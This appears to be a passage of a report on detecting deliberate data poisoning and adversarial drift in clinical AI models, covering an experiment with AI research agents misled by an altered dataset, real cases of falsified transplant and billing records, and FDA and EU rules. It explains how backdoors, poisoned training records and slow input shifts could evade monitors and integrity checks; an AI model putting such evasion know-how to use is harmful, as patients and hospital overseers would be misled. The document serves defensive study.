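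### Investigators who assume an honest mistake

Investigators can find suspicious data and still not consider manipulation. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested this in *Distributed Denial of Science* with three AI agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), which are programs that search for and analyse data with little supervision. The agents researched five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of driverless cars, but none were clinical. The experimenters had altered one of the datasets the agents could find to support a false conclusion, and had attached a misleading description to it.

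In 450 runs, the agents reported the false conclusion without any caveat about half the time. They noticed something wrong with the data in 6% of runs, and no combination of agent and instructions exceeded 14%. When they did notice, they blamed a methodological or reporting error rather than malice 85% of the time. Some agents questioned the authentic dataset because the altered dataset's description criticised it.

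A second set of 450 runs tested two remedies. When the experimenters told the agents to act as rigorous, critical scientists, detection rose from 8% to 31%. When they also had the agents audit where each dataset came from, detection reached 77%, and no agent reported the false conclusion without a caveat. The audit included a warning that someone might have manipulated the data. Disagreement with related datasets was the best predictor of whether an agent rated a dataset as high-risk, ahead of statistical oddities such as impossible values.

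An altered dataset was always available in these experiments, so an agent that blamed honest error was wrong, though in a hospital that guess would usually be right. The audit advised against using an authentic dataset in 2% of runs. If the same rates applied to drift alerts, with 77% of manipulated cases and 2% of the others flagged, and one alert in 200 came from manipulation, a flagged alert would have only about a 16% chance of being manipulation. It therefore makes sense to have every investigator consider manipulation as a possible cause and to provide independent data for comparison, but not to treat the investigator's conclusion as final.

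### The order of an investigation

There seems to be no standard procedure for investigating suspected manipulation of a clinical model. But if patients may be in immediate danger, the hospital should switch the model off or add manual checks before it investigates.

Otherwise, the hospital should preserve evidence first. Someone with no access to the model or its data feed should copy the access logs, the monitoring data, the feed's settings and every stored version of the model. The hospital should stop automatic deletion, postpone any retraining and tell as few people as possible until the copies are safe, since the person responsible may work on the ward or in the IT department.

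The next step is to rule out software and coding changes, because they are common and fairly quick to check. Investigators can compare the date of the change with updates to record software, laboratory codes, units and equipment. Even if the dates match, the update may explain only part of the change. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing the observed changes on older data with known answers, and treating changes in the population separately from faults in the data. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help. The experiments did not use a clinical model.

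For the ward model, suppose an update in month 3 began to drop some breathing rates. Investigators remove the same share of breathing rates from the previous year's records and rerun the model on those records. If the flag rate falls from 10% to 9.6%, the update explains 0.4 of the 1.4 percentage points, and investigators still have to find the cause of the remaining point.

They can then compare the affected ward with wards or hospitals that use the same version of the model. If flags have fallen everywhere, a change in the software or in treatment becomes a more likely explanation, although poisoning before the vendor distributed the model could have the same effect. Comparing records across many patients may raise privacy questions. Abtahi and colleagues note that US and European privacy law allows such analysis for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, but that hospitals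 need a formal procedure and a documented justification. It is better to arrange these before an alert.

If the model has been retrained on the suspect data, investigators can train another version without the records from the suspect source. Removing any data changes a model a little, so they should compare the result with versions that each leave out the same amount of data at random. Suppose the suspect source is a ward that supplied 5% of the training records, and leaving them out raises the detection rate for one patient group from 50% to 70%. If 20 other versions, each trained without a different random 5%, change the rate by no more than four points, the ward's records are clearly affecting detection. They might still be true records of unusual patients, so someone has to check a sample against an independent source. If the model is locked, retraining can't show whether its inputs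 were altered. Investigators can instead replace the suspect values with independent measurements and see whether the missing alerts return.

The hospital also has to decide whether to suspend the model, and it can make that decision without knowing anyone's intent. Suppose the model used to flag 60 of the 80 patients who deteriorate each month and now flags 50. The hospital would lose those 50 warnings by switching it off, unless staff replaced them with another check. Leaving it on could be worse if nurses watch unflagged patients less closely. If most of the missed patients are on one ward, the hospital could suspend the model there and keep it running elsewhere.

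The hospital can also go back to an older version, if one predates the problem. The system built by Afdideh and colleagues checks separately whether a new version may go live and whether the current one is still safe. When they gave it the 25,000 corrupted records, it rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the current one. If no earlier version is safe either, the hospital has to correct the inputs or work without the model.

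A hospital needs much stronger evidence to accuse a person than to suspend a model. It has to establish that the person, not a colleague using the same login, made the entries and knew they were false. If it cannot find the cause of a change, it should record the change as unexplained and keep the old reference data.

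## Known cases of manipulated clinical data

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of someone deliberately poisoning a deployed clinical model. The evidence that it could happen comes from experiments and hypothetical scenarios. Abtahi and colleagues, who drew on 41 security studies, describe their own scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. Rahi and colleagues note that researchers have built threat models for clinical AI mostly from laboratory demonstrations rather than recorded attacks.

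Neither study set out to search AI incident databases, regulators' notices or the news, so both could have missed a case. Rahi and colleagues used a catalogue of hackers' methods, a US government list of software flaws that attackers have exploited, and a national database of software flaws. An employee who altered training records would probably not appear in any of these sources.

People have, however, falsified the data or rules behind other clinical scoring and decision systems. None of the cases below was an attack on machine learning, but they are still useful because they involved insiders, real patients and changes that lasted for years.

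### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Suppose that *n* poisonings have taken place, and that each has an independent chance *d* of coming to light. The chance that the public record is still empty is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

If there had been ten poisonings, each with a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that none would be on record is 60%, compared with 0.1% if each had a 50% chance of discovery. An empty record is therefore reassuring only if people are looking for poisoning. It does count against very widespread poisoning, since even with a 5% chance of discovery for each case, the chance that 50 cases would all stay hidden is about 8%.

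Nobody knows the value of *d*, but it is probably low, since even the Mayo Clinic's monitoring platform never measured accuracy. Rahi and colleagues add that methods that leave few traces produce fewer incident reports. They warn defenders not to stop watching for the early stages of an intrusion just because reports of them are lacking.

Audits of German transplant medicine show how much the number of recorded violations can depend on how thoroughly auditors check. According to BioSkop (2012), a campaigning publication, the national audit commission discussed 114 irregularities in organ allocation between 2000 and the end of 2010. Its auditors sampled only 1% to 5% of allocation decisions. A later audit of every liver programme in the country found 218 violations at four hospitals in two years. The two counts measure different things, and one hospital disputed some of its violations, but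 the difference is too large for the earlier count to have been a good guide to how many violations occurred.

### German liver transplants

The Dutch foundation Eurotransplant matches donor organs with patients in eight European countries. It ranks most liver patients by their MELD (Model for End-stage Liver Disease) score, which estimates the risk of death within three months. A score of 6 corresponds to a risk of 1%, and the maximum score of 40 to a risk of 98%, according to a judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2017). Eurotransplant must follow the ranking even if it knows that a patient further down needs the liver more urgently.

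The standard formula uses three blood values:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, lowers creatinine and would make a patient look healthier than they are. The rules therefore set creatinine to 4.0 mg/dl if the patient has had at least two dialysis sessions in the previous week, as *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains.

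This correction gave doctors an easy way to raise a score without altering a blood result. A patient with a bilirubin of 3 mg/dl, an INR of 1.8 and a normal creatinine of 1.0 mg/dl has a score of 17. If someone falsely reports two dialysis sessions, the creatinine term rises by 9.57 × ln(4), or 13 points, and the score becomes 30.

The trial court in Göttingen found that a transplant surgeon at the city's university hospital had arranged such reports for six patients in 2010 and 2011. All six received livers after competing with inflated scores. The court examined two more patients, whom the surgeon had put on the waiting list although they had not gone six months without alcohol, as the rules then required. Someone had also falsely reported dialysis for one of them and a wrong bilirubin value for the other, but even with access to witnesses and files, the court could not establish that the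 surgeon had caused or approved this.

The hospital parted with the surgeon at the end of 2011 after suspicions arose, according to questions from members of parliament in Deutscher Bundestag's *Verstöße gegen Richtlinien zur Organspende* (2012). Verrel's *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (2020) reports that the audit commission uncovered the manipulation after an anonymous tip and that the case became public in August 2012. Laboratory results then revealed the extent of the manipulation. According to New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted*, many of the patients with supposed kidney trouble had normal levels of urea, which, like creatinine, builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The Local reported that the altered files often contained inconsistencies that an examiner could notice.

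The commission then examined all 24 German liver programmes for 2010 and 2011. DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* reports that the commission found signs of systematic and deliberate misstatements at four: Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and one of the Munich hospitals. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported 79 violations in Göttingen, 76 in Leipzig, 38 in Munich and 25 in Münster. Münster rejected 16 of its 25, arguing that the guidelines were ambiguous. Part of the disagreement was over which treatments counted as dialysis, so some entries may have been honest readings of an unclear rule.

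The Göttingen surgeon was acquitted in 2015 of attempted manslaughter and of causing bodily harm resulting in death. Prosecutors appealed on eight of the attempted manslaughter counts, and the BGH upheld the acquittal in 2017. The judges did not doubt that the dialysis reports were false. They accepted the trial court's view that the surgeon had trusted that any patient passed over would receive another suitable liver in time, so prosecutors had not proved intent to kill or injure. The trial court found no sign of improper payments. DW reports that a court later ordered Lower Saxony to pay the surgeon about €1.3 million for lost earnings, a decision open to appeal.

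The manipulation may also have harmed patients who had no connection with these hospitals. In the first half of 2013, 459 people in Germany donated organs after death, down from between 548 and 667 in the same period of earlier years. DRZE reports that observers attributed the decline to the scandal.

### The Houston liver programme

The German reports moved patients up a list. In Houston, a surgeon's changes stopped patients who were still listed as active from receiving offers.

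The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) maintains the US database that matches donated organs to patients. For each patient, the hospital enters criteria for acceptable donors, including limits on age and weight, and the system offers a liver only if the donor meets them. When a patient becomes too ill for surgery, the hospital is supposed to mark them as inactive after a formal review.

In April 2024, federal inspectors reviewed the records of 14 liver patients at Memorial Hermann-Texas Medical Center and found improper changes in 12, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New details emerge in Memorial Hermann transplant probe*. The changes typically came around the time a patient became ill, and nobody told the patients. One patient, hospitalized with sepsis, could receive a liver only from a donor under six years old who weighed between 70 and 200 pounds, and very few children that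 young weigh that much.

*Memorial Hermann doctor admitted to altering transplant list, records show* (Miller, 2024) gives other examples from the inspection report. One patient's maximum donor age went from 80 years to eight. Another patient's minimum donor weight rose from 15 pounds to 150 in 2018, more than five years before the hospital learned of the practice. The hospital confirmed that the surgeon in the report was Steve Bynon, who led the programme. Bynon told the inspectors that he made the changes to ensure "patients were safely transplanted", and that no other doctor at the hospital made them.

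Houston Landing's *Memorial Hermann doctor accused of secretly blocking liver transplants* reports that a complaint prompted the investigation. The hospital says it first learned of the changes on 22 March 2024, when the national transplant network informed it. It closed the liver programme within days and later limited access to the database, required a second person to validate entries, and introduced an audit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Hermann resumes liver transplant program*, the network declared the hospital a "member not in good standing" in February 2025, a sanction it had used only once before in 19 years, and the programme reopened that April.

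In the criminal case, no court had decided by August 2026 whether the entries were false statements under federal law. A grand jury indicted Bynon in January 2026 on five counts, each with a maximum sentence of five years, according to *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas). Prosecutors allege that patients, families and other members of the care team did not know about the entries. *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records* (The Independent) reports that, according to the indictment, one patient who died had been ineligible for offers for about 149 days and another for about 69, and that a third died two days after the alleged change. These are allegations, and the timing of a death does not show that the change caused it.

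In a motion to dismiss, Bynon acknowledged changing the criteria for five patients but said that they were too ill for a transplant and that the changes kept them on the active list until they recovered. The motion also said the changes were consistent with UNOS guidance from the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026). An unsigned report by Puresource News says that Bynon pleaded not guilty and that the trial was due to start on 22 June. The case was still open on 18 August, when *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reported that Bynon was expected back in court that Thursday. Three civil cases were also pending in May.

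### Practice Fusion and Medicare Advantage

Practice Fusion, which made medical record software for doctors' offices, altered its software's recommendations but not the patient data. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted soliciting nearly $1 million from an opioid maker, which later court filings identified as Purdue Pharma. In return, it let the maker's marketing staff help design a pain treatment alert meant to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids.

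The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019, when federal investigators were already examining the company. Doctors who saw it had no obvious way to know who had paid for it. A hospital that checked the software's inputs would have found nothing wrong, because the patient data were accurate.

Inflated diagnosis coding usually involves many more people. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover older and disabled Americans, and the government pays the insurers more for patients with more serious recorded diagnoses. Each patient has a risk score, and the payment is roughly a base rate multiplied by that score. If the base rate is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis adds 0.3 to the score, recording it earns the insurer another $3,600 a year, whether or not the patient is treated for it.

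In January 2026, affiliates of the health care group Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations about such codes. The Department of Justice alleged that between 2009 and 2018 Kaiser pressed its doctors to add diagnoses to the notes of past visits, sometimes months later, including conditions that had played no part in the visit. Former employees had sued under a law that rewards whistleblowers. The settlement did not determine whether Kaiser was liable.

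### Which checks would have raised an alert

| Case | Who had access | What changed | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German liver transplants | Staff at transplant centres | Reports of dialysis, laboratory values | At least 2010 to 2011 | Anonymous tip, then an audit |
| Houston liver programme | The surgeon who led it | Limits on donors' age and weight | More than five years, judging by the inspectors' earliest example | A complaint, then the transplant network |
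| Practice Fusion | The software company, with a drug maker's staff | The design of an alert | July 2016 to spring 2019 | Federal investigation |
| Kaiser Permanente (alleged) | Doctors, under pressure from the organisation | Diagnoses added to past visits | 2009 to 2018 | Former employees |

People exposed these cases, and there is no sign that a statistical monitor raised the first alert in any of them. Nobody seems to have been running a suitable monitor, however, so the cases do not show that monitors are useless. They are also a biased sample, because the table can only include manipulation that someone noticed.

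Comparing fields within a patient's record would probably have worked best in both transplant cases. A rule that flags donors under six who weigh over 70 pounds needs no statistics or earlier data, and it could have flagged that entry immediately. In Germany, software could have compared each report of dialysis with the patient's urea or the hospital's treatment records. Because these checks look for contradictions within one patient's record, they work even in a programme as small as Houston's, which had 38 patients on its liver list when it closed. A careful manipulator could still avoid them by falsifying both fields.

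The Houston hospital could also have counted the offers each patient received. Suppose an active patient receives one every 20 days on average, at random times. The chance of receiving none is then about 3% over 69 days and 0.06% over 149 days. Among 38 patients, about one would go 69 days without an offer by chance, but a 149-day gap would stand out. Real waiting times vary with blood group and urgency, so the hospital would have to adjust for both.

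In Germany, comparing hospitals might have revealed the problem. If 10% of liver patients normally need dialysis, a programme with 100 patients should report about ten. Twenty false reports would raise that to 30, almost seven standard deviations above the expected number. A programme that specialised in patients with kidney disease could report just as many, so an auditor would still need to see the treatment records.

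Auditing a small sample of allocation decisions would have been much less likely to detect the manipulation. If the 79 violations in Göttingen had all affected separate decisions, a random 1% sample would have had a 45% chance of including none of them, and a 5% sample a 2% chance. An affected decision would have looked correct even if it was sampled, because Eurotransplant had applied its rules properly to false data. An auditor could find the false data only by comparing the report with the patient's file at the hospital.

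Public registry figures that Newsday cited in April 2024 showed that more patients than expected had died in recent years while waiting for a liver at the Houston hospital. The figures alone could not have revealed the altered criteria, because sicker patients and a shortage of donors, among other things, can also raise mortality. But they could have given the hospital a reason to look at individual records sooner.

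The same check would have been weaker in Germany because the patients with inflated scores received transplants, which changed their outcomes. Without transplants, their scores should have looked badly calibrated, since a patient whose true score is 17 should be much less likely to die within three months than one whose true score is 30. The patients who lost a place were spread across other hospitals in eight countries, so no single programme would have seen a pattern.

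Hashes and digital signatures would not have exposed the false entries in either transplant case, because people with legitimate access made them. Timestamps would have been more useful in the Kaiser case. The diagnosis code and the visit note could have matched, since the doctor had allegedly added the diagnosis to both, but the edit history would show that the addition came months after the visit. Late additions can be honest corrections, so a better sign of manipulation is a large number of them, nearly all of which raise payment.

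The best time to detect the bias in Practice Fusion's alert was before it went live. A reviewer independent of the company's sales staff could have compared the alert's advice with published guidelines and asked who had written it. Monitoring the alert rate for changes would have done little, because the alert was biased from its first day and there was no earlier, unbiased version to compare it with.

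Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which an insider at the organ allocation network alters historical data. They estimate that the poisoning would take three to five years to detect, not much less than the Houston changes took, although they have low confidence in the scenario. In the real transplant cases, insiders at hospitals changed the records of current patients. If developers later train an allocation model on records from those years, the false entries could poison its training data, even though the people who made them did not intend this.

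## What United States regulators require and can see

The FDA reviews many clinical models before they go on sale and collects reports of harm afterwards, but it has no central way to track how they perform in hospitals (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). Its chance of noticing slow manipulation therefore depends on what manufacturers and hospitals must report. It also has no authority over software that doesn't count as a medical device.

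### Which clinical models count as devices

In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for running a health care facility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA therefore does not review a program that schedules operating rooms, even if someone alters its data to delay a patient's surgery.

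Congress also excluded decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

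The fourth criterion offers little protection against input manipulation, because the basis shown to the doctor would include the false data. A doctor who sees a falsified but normal breathing rate listed as the reason for a low score has no cause to doubt the score.

In January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced 2022 guidance on how to apply these criteria. Software that gives a single recommendation would normally fail the third criterion. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the FDA does not define. The National Law Review reports that the FDA also no longer treats support for time-critical decisions as a reason for software to fail the third criterion.

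Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* describes an example from the guidance in which software estimates future heart risk from established data, such as weight, smoking history and blood pressure. This software can stay outside FDA review unless it predicts imminent events, which can still make software a device.

| Software | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds tumours on scans | Device | It analyses medical images |
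| Estimates future heart risk from established data | Can be outside FDA review | It can meet all four criteria |
| Predicts an imminent heart problem | Device | The event is imminent |
| Recommends the only clinically appropriate treatment | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | January 2026 policy, if the software meets the other criteria |
| Schedules operating rooms | Outside FDA review | It supports administration |

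By analogy, the hypothetical ward model would probably be a device, because it predicts deterioration within 24 hours. An alert like Practice Fusion's might not be one, if doctors could review the basis for its advice. If a clinical model is not a device, the FDA duties described below do not apply to it, but a hospital must still protect the data under HIPAA.

### Binding duties and recommendations

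Unlike laws and regulations, FDA guidance generally does not bind manufacturers. "Should" in guidance means that the FDA recommends something, and a manufacturer may meet the underlying legal requirement in another way.

| Document | Force | Relevance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Law | Manufacturers must plan for security flaws and fix them |
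| 21 CFR Part 803 | Regulation | Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain incidents |
| 21 CFR Part 820 | Regulation | Manufacturers must manage risks and correct faults |
| Cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Recommendations | Covers logs, signatures and integrity checks |
| PCCP guidance, August 2025 | Recommendations | Covers updates that need no new application |
| AI device guidance, January 2025 | Draft | Lists data poisoning and deliberate drift as risks |

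### Section 524B and the cybersecurity guidance

Section 524B, which Congress passed in 2022, applies to any "cyber device", meaning a device that contains software the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts even a device with a USB port as able to connect. Most clinical models sold as devices probably qualify.

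A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, along with a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes to keep the device and related systems secure. It must regularly release patches for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk and, as soon as possible, patch critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. These duties begin with an application, so an older device comes under section 524B only when its manufacturer has to apply for approval of a change.

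The FDA's current guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions dates from 3 February 2026 and replaced a version from June 2025. It aligns the recommendations with new quality management rules that took effect on 2 February 2026. The FDA issued it under a procedure for minor changes and technical clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

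Several of the FDA's recommendations would help someone investigating manipulation. The agency advises manufacturers to store security logs outside the device, record changes to the device's settings, and tell users how the device captures forensic evidence. It also recommends testing security regularly after release, for example once a year.

Other recommendations show the limits of a cybersecurity approach. The guidance recommends that manufacturers check that nobody has altered incoming data, but acknowledges that cryptographic checks do not verify whether the data are valid. It also suggests checking, where appropriate, that values fall within safe limits. If a nurse entered a false breathing rate of 16, the value would pass both checks, and the nurse would not have exploited any flaw that the manufacturer could patch.

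The guidance could also complicate the response to poisoning. It advises against letting a device return to an earlier software version unless absolutely necessary for safety, because old versions may have security flaws that attackers can exploit. A hospital that discovers poisoning may need to go back to a version trained before the false records arrived. To allow this, the guidance suggests that the manufacturer digitally sign an authorisation for the older version. The hospital would need to know before an incident whether its supplier can provide one.

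Retraining may receive little security review. The FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. When such a change needs an application, the manufacturer can submit shorter documentation, including whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities. Retraining on new hospital data could qualify, since it may change only the model's parameters. Lighter review is reasonable for ordinary security flaws, because retraining does not open a new network connection, but retraining is also when poisoned records enter the model. The FDA says it will still consider known security concerns for any type of change.

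### The draft that names deliberate drift

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes slow manipulation much more directly. Its list of AI risks that cyber threats can affect includes data poisoning, backdoors planted during training, and performance drift. In its example of drift, someone shifts the input data slightly over time until the model makes inaccurate predictions. This is adversarial drift, although the draft does not use the term.

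The FDA published the draft on 7 January 2025 and marked it "Not for Implementation". It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. A year earlier, the FDA had planned to finish it only if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive.

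To counter data poisoning, the draft suggests validating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, and using integrity checks such as hashes. It has no separate remedy for performance drift caused by an attacker, but it suggests continuous performance monitoring to counter forged data that could bias a model.

Some other suggestions are less convincing. One is to embed a hidden watermark in a model, which can prove who owns the model but cannot identify a false record. Another is secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations train a model together without revealing their data to one another. Like federated learning, this makes it harder for outsiders to screen a hospital's records.

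The draft also recommends differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can affect a model, usually by adding random noise during training. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. For *k* records, the limit becomes

*e*^(*k*ε)

With ε = 1, one record can change a probability by a factor of up to 2.7. For 250 records, the limit is *e*^250, or about 10^108, so the formal guarantee would not protect a hospital against a few hundred coordinated false records. The noise might still weaken a backdoor in practice.

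### Who has to monitor performance

The draft also recommends that manufacturers generally have a performance monitoring plan to detect changes in a device's accuracy, inputs and users, correct any problems, and tell users the results. The plan should also look for corrupted data, such as missing values and duplicate records. These checks could catch crude manipulation, but a careful manipulator would leave no missing values or duplicate records.

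The FDA notes that staff may be less likely to notice a decline in a device's performance when the device is highly automated, or when it predicts a future event and different professionals handle the follow-up. The ward model fits the second description, because the nurse who sees a low score in the evening may be at home when the patient deteriorates the next morning.

Whether the FDA sees the monitoring plan depends on how the device reaches the market. Most AI devices have used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application unless the rules for that type of device do. It can require a plan for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, or make one a condition of approval for a high-risk device.

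A manufacturer without such a requirement still has to manage risks and correct faults under Part 820. But the FDA generally does not assess compliance with those rules when it reviews a 510(k) application, so it could clear a clinical model without seeing how the manufacturer would notice a slow decline.

### Retraining under a change control plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer update a device without a new application. The plan describes what the manufacturer will change and how it will assess each change. According to the Congressional Research Service, under the 2022 law that established PCCPs, a plan includes performance requirements and covers labelling or notifying users.

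The FDA's recommendations for AI devices are in its final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The guidance covers what goes into a plan and when a change still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

The FDA may review the plan once and never review the retrained versions, so the manufacturer has to catch a poisoned version with its own tests. For a device with full premarket approval, the law exempts a change from further review only if the device remains safe and effective. A harmful poisoned version would not meet that condition, but the manufacturer can act only if it knows something is wrong.

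Performance requirements can miss poisoning that affects a small group. In the earlier example where detection fell from 80% to 50% in one group, the overall rate was still 78.5%, so the new version would pass a requirement to detect at least 75% of cases.

A plan with a separate minimum for that group would block the version if the test set contained enough of the group's cases. The manufacturer could also commit to freezing and screening the training data before each update and comparing every new version with the original. The plan for the lung diagnosis system Fibresolve held each retrained version to the original accuracy targets. This prevents a series of small losses from lowering the standard, but it does not detect a backdoor.

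### From an incident to a report

After a device is on the market, the FDA's main source of information about harm is incident reporting. Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out who must report, and when:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA, and the manufacturer if known | 10 work days |
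| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury of the same kind, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | A reportable event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 work days |

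Hospitals may report a malfunction that has not led to a death or serious injury, but they do not have to. The FDA publishes reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

Suppose a patient dies after the ward model gave a low score and no alert. A doctor would first have to suspect that the missing alert contributed to the death, which is not obvious because the model misses 20 of the 80 patients who deteriorate each month even when it is working normally. If manipulation raises that number to 30, each missed patient has only a one-in-three chance of having been missed because of the manipulation. The patient's record may not show whether manipulation was the cause, so the hospital could reasonably treat every case as an ordinary limitation of the model.

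The pattern is much clearer in the totals. Sensitivity has fallen from 75% to 62.5%, and a fall this large would reach *z* = 3 after about 108 deteriorating patients, or six weeks of data. But Part 803 does not require the hospital to calculate sensitivity or send every patient's outcome to the manufacturer.

A slow decline can still lead to a report if the manufacturer measures it. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include claims on the label. If the label claims a sensitivity of 75%, a sustained rate of 62.5% could count as a malfunction, and the manufacturer would have to report it if it was likely to cause death or serious injury. Under the five-day rule, a manufacturer may also learn of the need for action from trend analysis, but only if it collects data on outcomes.

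If someone manipulates an input, such as by entering a false breathing rate, and the model calculates the correct score for it, the manufacturer could argue that the software worked as intended. The hospital may still have to report a resulting death, because Part 803 covers deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to and counts user error as a possible contribution. But unless someone had already investigated the data, the report would probably describe a wrong entry or a missed alert rather than manipulation.

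Even a large number of reports would be hard to interpret. MAUDE does not record how many patients each device has been used on, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the reports alone. Ten reports could come from a dangerous model in two hospitals or from a good one in 700 hospitals. Reports might also increase only because staff have become more willing to file them.

### New sources of information for the FDA

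The FDA and Congress have both recognised that they know too little about how AI devices perform in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued in September, the FDA asked how to measure real-world performance and detect changes over time, but did not mention tampering. Congress separately ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, some stakeholders consider the current powers adequate, while others want new ones.

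In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). These topics are broad enough to include deliberate manipulation as well as drift. As of June 2026, the agency appeared not to have authorised any generative AI device, although hospitals were already using generative tools.

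Of the recent moves, the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 relate most clearly to deliberate manipulation, because they include finishing the January 2025 draft. If the final version keeps the passages on data poisoning and adversarial drift, those passages will become current but nonbinding FDA recommendations. The priorities also include drafting advice on generative AI.

The FDA has also hired ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to help measure how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract on 18 November 2026 but did not give its value or a timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also said ECRI had extended its own problem-reporting network to AI. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

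According to Yesil, the project will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. Yesil describes the aim as catching drift and problems with fitting software into hospital systems before they harm patients; detecting deliberate manipulation is not a stated aim.

The data could still reveal manipulation if the project keeps each hospital's results separate. Suppose 20 hospitals like the one with the ward model take part, and at one of them the flag rate falls from 10% by 0.2 percentage points a month. That hospital's average rate is 1.2 points lower in the second half of the year than in the first, which gives a *z* of about 3.3. If analysts pool all 20 hospitals, the fall shrinks to 0.06 points and *z* to about 0.7, too small to notice.

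A year of data also has to serve as its own baseline unless hospitals supply earlier records. If the manipulation had started two years before and had already levelled off, the two halves of the year would look the same. Comparing the hospital with the other 19 might show that its rate was unusually low, but healthier patients could also explain that, so someone would still have to examine the hospital's records to find the cause.

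## What European and British rules require

In the European Union, manufacturers must look for trends in how their medical devices perform, as well as report individual deaths and injuries. The EU's AI Act also explicitly requires makers of high-risk systems to address data poisoning and altered inputs, but this requirement does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Great Britain has surveillance rules similar to the EU's device rules but nothing comparable to the AI Act.

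### Surveillance plans and periodic reports

The main device law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), or Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It covers software meant to diagnose or predict disease, so the ward model would count as a device. Articles 83 and 84 require the manufacturer to write a surveillance plan, then collect and analyse data on the device's performance and safety for as long as it is in use.

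Articles 85 and 86 require the manufacturer to summarise the results in a report. The manufacturer must update it at least once a year for devices in the two highest risk classes, IIb and III, at least every two years for class IIa, and when necessary for class I, the lowest. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher.

For classes IIa and above, the report must include sales figures, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. These figures help show how common incidents are relative to use, which the FDA's database cannot do. The manufacturer shares the report with its notified body, an organisation that checks devices before they go on sale, but Article 86 requires the notified body to review it only for class III and implantable devices. For other devices, a regulator sees the report on request.

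### Serious incidents

Article 87 requires a manufacturer to report any serious incident that its device may reasonably have caused, and to report on time even if it is unsure whether the incident qualifies. The deadline is 15 days after the manufacturer learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone died or their health unexpectedly and seriously worsened. For a serious public health threat, the deadline is two days.

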